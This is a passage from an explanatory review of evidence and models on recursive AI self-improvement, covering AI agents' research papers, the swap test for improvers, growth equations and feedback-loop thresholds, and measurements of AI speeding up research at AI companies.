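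Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and more money for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and did all of the engineering, including fixing broken machines. Their first ideas were much like those the human researchers had started with. But the personas paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the other paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

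The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ideas within hours, and wrote papers about what didn't work. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers available to the agents often made the same criticisms that the human experts made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

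The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them grade more harshly. Blind review has problems too, since reruns of NeurIPS's review process suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and that two papers are a very small sample.

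The agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so the experiment may have measured poor planning as well as poor research ability. But a second test makes it less likely that spending more would have been enough. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's own agent software. The model spent its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. Both models are now several months old, and newer ones may do better.

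Agents that choose their own questions have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five papers that a coding agent produced without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty.

These results support the skeptics' view that choosing what to work on is harder to automate than doing the work. They don't show how much this would slow AI progress, which depends on whether Anthropic is right that most of that progress is incremental.

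### The test for true recursion

A later generation of a system counts as evidence of recursion if it is better at making improvements, and not only better at the task. A rising score on the task can't show whether the system has also become better at improving itself.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later improver looks eight times better even though the two are equally good. Gains may also shrink because an agent is close to a perfect score, even while its improver is still getting better.

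The solution is a "swap test". Researchers take an earlier and a later improver, start both from the same agent, give them the same budget, and compare the agents they produce on tasks that played no part in the selection. If g(s, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on agent s, the test asks whether

g(s, later improver) > g(s, earlier improver)

Few researchers have compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies from papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it. Of the 26 that claimed to have built a better improver, only four made this comparison. Interest in the subject is growing quickly. Of the 173 papers their search found in October 2026, 106 had appeared since the start of September.

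Some systems do take an agent's ability to improve into account. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

The clearest positive result comes from a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite both the agents and the procedure that modifies them. They first ran it on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Then they froze the improvers that had evolved and had them build an agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

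In a swap test, the original improver and the evolved ones each had 50 rounds, starting from the same simple agent. The evolved improvers passed, with a median gain of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original's median gain was zero. During their earlier runs, the evolved improvers had given themselves a memory for lessons and a way to track which changes worked.

Part of this gain came from fixing an elementary fault, since the simple agent had scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The original improver, a very weak baseline, failed to fix even that in most of its runs. In a longer comparison, both systems could keep rewriting their improvers for 200 rounds. The system that started with the evolved improver finished at 0.64 and the other at 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting with a better improver helped early on but gave no clear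 lasting advantage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

Weco tried a harder version, which it calls the "ignition test". It put an agent from the middle of its eight-day run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent, over three 50-round runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many rounds, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to draw a conclusion. Matching an improver that took engineers two years to develop is impressive, but it doesn't show that the loop had begun to speed itself up.

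So there is evidence that a system can become better at improving, at least from a weak start. STOP's results with GPT-4 also support this. Showing that such gains compound would take a series of swap tests in which each generation's advantage is larger than the one before, and none of these experiments has produced one, partly because of cost. Srikanth and colleagues say that enough runs to settle even their single comparison would have been too expensive.

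## 2023 to 2026: models of whether self-improvement feeds on itself

Other researchers have studied compounding gains with mathematical models of how research produces better AI. They use these models to work out what it would take for progress to keep speeding up while the number of people and chips stays constant. In these models, the answer depends on whether AI labour grows faster than research gets harder. Their numbers differ, and modest changes to poorly measured inputs can reverse the result.

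### The growth equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Ord gives it in this form:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents describe two obstacles:

- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
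- β, which is greater than zero, measures how much harder improvements are to find once people have made the easier ones.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a constant number of researchers, that rate falls as A rises, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that this happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

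Now suppose that AI can do all the research. A company with a fixed amount of compute C can run more AI researchers as its algorithms become more efficient, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is greater than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Solomonoff's 1985 model used the same kind of feedback but did not allow for research getting harder.

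Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, works through cases in which the first doubling takes a month. The table shows one case with β below 1 and one with β above 1, with λ equal to 1 in both.

| | Research gets harder quickly (β = 1.43) | Research gets harder slowly (β = 0.33) |
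|---|---|---|
| Work per doubling, compared with the last | 2.7 times | 1.26 times |
| AI researchers, compared with the last doubling | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time per doubling, compared with the last | 1.35 times | 0.63 times |
| Length of the first five doublings, in days | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

On the right, infinitely many doublings fit into about twelve weeks. Nobody expects this to happen literally, because efficiency must have some limit. On the left, the process is dying out, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in ten months. So even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could cause a lot of change before it faded.

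Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate λ/β from historical data before AI takes over the work. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, that rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of research labour. This ratio, usually written r, is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

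Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most are above 1, but the image recognition estimate counts everyone who worked in the field as research labour, whatever they were working on. It also measures how efficiently a system can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them.

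*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts with the image recognition figure and adjusts it step by step for an AI company that has automated its research.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models possible | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve models after training | 4 |
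| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger computers no longer open up new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The result is barely above the line, and it depends on rough judgments. For example, the first adjustment doubles r. That factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and leaving everything else alone would give a final r of 1.02. Davidson and Houlden allow for such uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They treat equal multiples as equally likely, which makes the chance that r is above 1:

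ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 58 percent

They then simulate what would happen if AI replaced every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labour rises 900-fold, but duplicated work and the need for experiments reduce its effect. Their simple formula gives a speedup of 30^0.3 for the extra copies and 30^0.5 for the faster thinking, or about 15 times combined. To be cautious, they use a median speedup of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. The simulation also caps efficiency at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above its starting point, and steadily lowers r as efficiency approaches the cap.

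With compute held constant, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years. Much of this comes from the initial jump in the speed of software progress. At the median values, each doubling of software efficiency at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and progress begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude. But they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software progress at eight times its recent speed would by itself produce four years of overall progress in a year. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on how well AI can replace researchers as on whether the feedback sustains itself.

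The ceiling is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it partly by listing ways an AI could learn more efficiently than a person, such as studying better material for more of the day. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The compute-bottleneck objection is that a million AI researchers without additional chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Its strength depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

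Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much research gets done.

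Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research and both start at 1. Labour then rises to 1,000 while compute stays the same. Under the standard formula, total research effort rises to:

- 266 if σ is 2;
- 32 if σ is 1;
- just under 2 if σ is 0.5, and it can never exceed 2, however much labour the company adds.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for accelerating progress in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of the research effort must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that research gets easier as it advances. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

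To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. By this measure, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

But a researcher who wants to improve the largest models may need experiments nearly as large as those models, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of compute. Training runs had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as would be expected if researchers could not replace it. This time, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The model does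 not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether the unit of compute is a calculation or a large experiment. The available data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had figures for training compute but not for research compute, so they assumed that research always used a third as much. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant,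 but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first estimate is also fragile, because another way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the threshold between the two conclusions.

Both extremes are hard to believe. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that important inventions help most at large scale, which suggests that small experiments can't replace all the large ones. But AI companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year, which would be strange if extra researchers added nothing without more large experiments. Careful researchers can also choose better experiments, find bugs before an expensive run and learn from smaller tests.

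Even the middle case, with σ equal to 1, can prevent acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, or 1.1 in natural logarithms. On the same scale, research compute grows at 1.3 and labour at 0.85. Compute has a weight of two thirds and labour one third, so research inputs together grow at about 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If compute stopped growing, AI could increase only labour, and the effective r would be a third of 0.96, or about 0.32, far below the 1 needed for acceleration.

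Davidson and Houlden also set σ to 1, but they lower r by only a quarter when compute stops growing. They argue that the largest experiments matter most, and that companies can't run more of them than before because each one has grown along with the models. If so, growth in compute contributed little to past progress. They add that work on fine-tuning, prompting and tools needs fewer large experiments. The argument is reasonable, but like Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, it depends on the number of large experiments, which has not been measured. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to measure directly how much their progress depends on compute.

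### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They trace one improvement through a feedback loop in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and the product of the three is the strength of the loop. If the product exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

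They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their inputs are:

- **Research effort to algorithms: 1.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, and ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- **Algorithms to capability: 6.5.** Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so a tenfold gain adds about 15.
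- **Capability to research effort: unknown.** Call it x, the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if 1 × x × 6.5 is greater than 1, so x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

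For a rough idea of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. They set this against the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and assume that the older model had given no measurable benefit. The gain per point is then:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

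Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. The feedback more than doubles the original gain, but each further gain is smaller than the last. To reach the threshold where the gains stop shrinking, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive over the same 16 points, instead of four times.

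This result is much less secure than the arithmetic. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because people reported their own gains. It also describes employees' work, while research effort includes experiments that AI may not speed up. Correcting either problem would make the estimated loop weaker. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one that supplies the 16 points.

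An average over the whole period could hide a recent change in the opposite direction. If the early models added nothing and the entire fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the recent figure would be right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect of each point is rising.

The assumed return to research matters just as much. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but such estimates vary widely. The table changes only this input.

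| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.63 | 24 percent |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15 percent |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7 percent |

Anson Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, which would put the observed 9 percent above the threshold. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. Until they do, the calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for ruling out self-sustaining acceleration.

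Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently arrived at a similar threshold, using a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease. The number compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research has become. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress is not evidence that self-improvement sustains itself. Self-improvement that has only just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress at first.

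Burtsev's model also shows why studying one company at a time may be misleading. Suppose there are two equal companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. Neither company would sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Published papers, shared tools and staff who change employers could carry improvements between companies.

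### How long each generation takes

The equations so far assume that improvement is continuous, with a better algorithm helping researchers as soon as somebody thinks of it. In practice, a company has to develop, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

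Continuous growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. In the usual equation, where dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any power above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. But if dA/dt equals A × log A, the growth rate keeps rising and A is still finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

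The time capability takes to double can shrink toward zero without capability ever becoming infinite. This is rare in continuous models but normal when improvement comes in steps. Suppose each generation takes six months, and the first doubles capability, the next multiplies it by 4, then 8, then 16, and so on. Capability rises about 1,000-fold in two years and about 4 × 10^16-fold in five. It stays finite because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period.

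Capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if it grows without limit and generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times that keep halving, as in Yudkowsky's calculation, meet the second condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

Ord doubts that companies can keep shortening the whole self-improvement loop. AI can rewrite the prompts and tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to pretrain takes months, and a new way to make chips can take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they probably run out of improvements while the slow parts stay the same. This fits the results from the agents that rewrote only their own code, whose gains levelled off.

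He thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then speed up as AI shortens each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, it would settle at a faster exponential rate, then level off near some limit.

Burtsev's model gives a similar limit. However much research a company does, improvements can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, they can multiply by at most 2.25 in a year.

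Davidson and Houlden tested whether the time needed for retraining would change their forecast. They assumed that the company would use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, so that training time halved each time the pace of progress doubled. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. This suggests that retraining is only a small obstacle to a few years of very fast progress, provided companies can keep shortening their training runs. The result doesn't contradict Ord, whose argument is mainly about growth that never stops accelerating.

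Ord's argument doesn't show that self-improvement is safe. Even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade's progress every year. Ord suggests that policymakers could require the leading companies to report their generation times. Those figures would be useful because an elasticity above 1 today doesn't show how long it will stay there. Growth near the borderline is also so sensitive to small differences that rough measurements of capability may never show which side it is on.

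### Better at what?

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. A single number for capability can't represent AI getting much better at improving algorithms and only slightly better at other work. Only narrow capability needs to be part of the self-improvement loop, so AI could accelerate its own development for some time while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace.

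They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably appear first in software, games and mathematics, where a program can easily check the results. Progress could remain slow in fields that need physical experiments, private information or judgments that nobody can score.

The narrow loop could also stall early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute by a factor of 100, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency has not quite doubled. The process AI can't improve now uses nearly all the compute. Some methods also have a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt, which would look like self-sustaining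 acceleration until the easier improvements ran out.

A score that rises toward infinity may mean equally little. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity as its success rate on one kind of task reaches 100 percent. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has the same property. It could go to infinity while the system still needed far more practice than a person to learn something new.

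A loop that raised benchmark scores faster and faster would therefore not necessarily produce human-level learning. It might if AI researchers found a better learning algorithm along the way, as Patel and Davidson expect. The models can't show how likely this is, because they extrapolate the usual returns to research and contain no information about which discoveries remain.

### Money as part of the loop

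The calculations above all hold compute constant, but better AI can bring in more revenue to buy compute. That revenue pays for larger training runs, more experiments and better data, which lead to more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the one that runs through algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of all the loops exceeds 1, so it can happen even when the algorithm loop is too weak on its own.

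They have not yet estimated the combined condition, but their other figures give an idea of what it would take. If the algorithm loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops have to supply 0.44. An increase in training compute raises the index as much as an equal proportional gain in efficiency, so the elasticity is again 6.5. Counting only the money that goes into training compute, each index point would have to raise a company's budget by:

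0.44 / 6.5 = 0.068, or about 7 percent

Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, better models would have to roughly triple the budget. That is not extreme for an industry whose revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so the economic loops may be strong enough to carry a leading company over the threshold. But all the doubts about the 0.56 also apply to this rough calculation, which treats revenue growth as the result of better models when some of it came from more people trying AI.

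A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if every company's budget triples, the companies compete for a limited supply. Building chip factories and power plants also takes much longer than writing a better algorithm. Local opposition can slow construction further. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

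For the economy as a whole, the loop still looks weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Extra growth of that size would pay for very little computing power compared with what AI companies already buy.

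In these economic loops, funding is part of how AI improves itself. EURISKO won tournaments but earned no money that Lenat could have spent on a faster computer for the next version. A coding model can help write its successor and also bring in money for the chips to train it. But most of the leading companies' spending still comes from investors rather than customers, so the loop can continue even while spending exceeds revenue, as long as investors expect AI to keep improving. It would weaken quickly if they stopped expecting that.

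## 2025 to 2026: measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much AI adds to research. The September calibration took its estimate of this from a staff survey, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

### Asking people, and timing them

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up programming comes from a randomized trial in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. AI increased it by 19 percent, yet afterwards they believed that AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

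The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. AI also helps least when someone already knows a large project thoroughly. METR later had trouble repeating the trial because many developers didn't want to work without AI and held back the tasks where they thought it would help most. But the gap between how fast developers thought they were and their measured times is a good reason to distrust surveys.

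Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who present the poll in *When AI builds itself*, expect the true figure to be somewhat lower and cite METR's research as a reason. METR (2026) had considered a survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

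### Eight times as much code

Favaro and Clark also give a figure that doesn't depend on opinion. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies for research productivity. According to METR's summary, he concludes that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple version of the calculation shows how the result depends on the assumptions. If code and all other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and only the amount of code changes, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about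 2.8, when code has half the weight, and doubles when code has a third of the weight.

Suppose instead that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that coding used to take half of an engineer's time. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code would mean that most of the new code is for things nobody would have bothered to do before. Some of it clearly is, such as the more than 800 fixes for one class of errors that Claude shipped in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had never considered the fixes worth that much of anyone's time, so their value to the company must have been less than that of four years of an engineer's work.

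More code also needs more review. Favaro and Clark report that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude now also reviews every proposed change.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tests each new Claude model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to get 52 times faster, but the comparison between models is fair.

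Claude has done well on another open problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, for about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

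To measure judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

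These numbers don't mean that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, because every case was one where a person had chosen badly. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. If the two groups together were typical of research, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions:

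0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p) > 0.5, so p > 0.68

The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had not produced useful results, while nobody had tried the model's choice. The test is better evidence that successive models are improving than that they match people.

### Half of a morning's work

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output went to high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute, so AI was only one possible cause.

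OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the complex code that runs finished models.

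The rise is hard to interpret because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If agents succeeded at 70 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones in both months, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 22 to 60 percent would double the overall success rate from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level work than before, so the agents may have improved by more than the figures show.

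Even a real doubling in the success rate saves less time than it seems to. Take a three-hour task where checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and a person has to start over if the agent failed. The average time a person spends is then:

- 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours at a 23 percent success rate, a speedup of 1.07;
- 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours at a 46 percent success rate, a speedup of 1.4.

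Researchers would do better by delegating only the tasks that agents do reliably, such as monitoring runs. They can also run several agents at once, as more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now do.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up in return for three months with the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. A team that gets the same amount done with 60 percent of its people is getting about 1.7 times as much from each person (1/0.6). At Anthropic's fourfold figure, a team could give up 75 percent. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, and managers may be reluctant to lose colleagues, but people seem to value agents less when they have to imagine giving up staff for them.

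The source of the ideas may matter more than any of these percentages. The people OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI contributed to a model's design as well as to the work of building it.

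### METR inside Anthropic

Productivity figures can't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

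The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

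The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. No experiment can check this estimate, since nobody can rerun the year without AI. The index has also sped up before for another reason. Epoch AI found that after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the leading score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. That speedup was larger than the one METR measured, and it came from a new method that people had developed.

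METR had evidence for its attribution beyond the curve itself, but Anthropic redacted most of that evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". So most of the speedup apparently came from people working faster with AI.

In comments to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu also credited recursive self-improvement for better models and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). An executive's remark is much weaker evidence than METR's data, and companies competing for customers and staff have an interest in making such claims.

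Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the findings may not carry over to more complicated work. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open research questions and found that they handled the engineering but chose and judged ideas badly, which is a reason for caution. But a model that can't do good research alone can still save an expert hours, and a company's pace depends on the combined work of its people and models.

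### Faster is not self-sustaining

If AI doubled every researcher's productivity and then stopped improving at research, progress would speed up once. It would then slow down again if the number of people and chips stayed constant.

Keeping up the acceleration would take a lot of extra research effort. According to the September figures, research inputs had to triple each year to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling. If Anthropic stopped hiring people and buying chips, AI would have to supply that whole tripling each year, or a ninefold increase each year to sustain twice the pace. Anthropic's staff reported a total gain of fourfold compared with before AI helped them, and the company kept growing while METR was measuring.

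METR's numbers make it possible to redo the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues without the staff survey. The following calculation is rough, and starts from Davidson and Houlden's estimate that software and compute each contributed half of earlier progress:

1. Call the old pace 1, with 0.5 from compute and 0.5 from algorithms. The new pace is 1.9. If compute still contributes 0.5, algorithms contribute 1.4.
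2. AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, algorithms would have contributed 0.68.
3. AI therefore made algorithmic progress 1.4/0.68, or about 2.1, times as fast.
4. Spread over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues used, this is ln 2.1 / 16, or about 5 percent per point.

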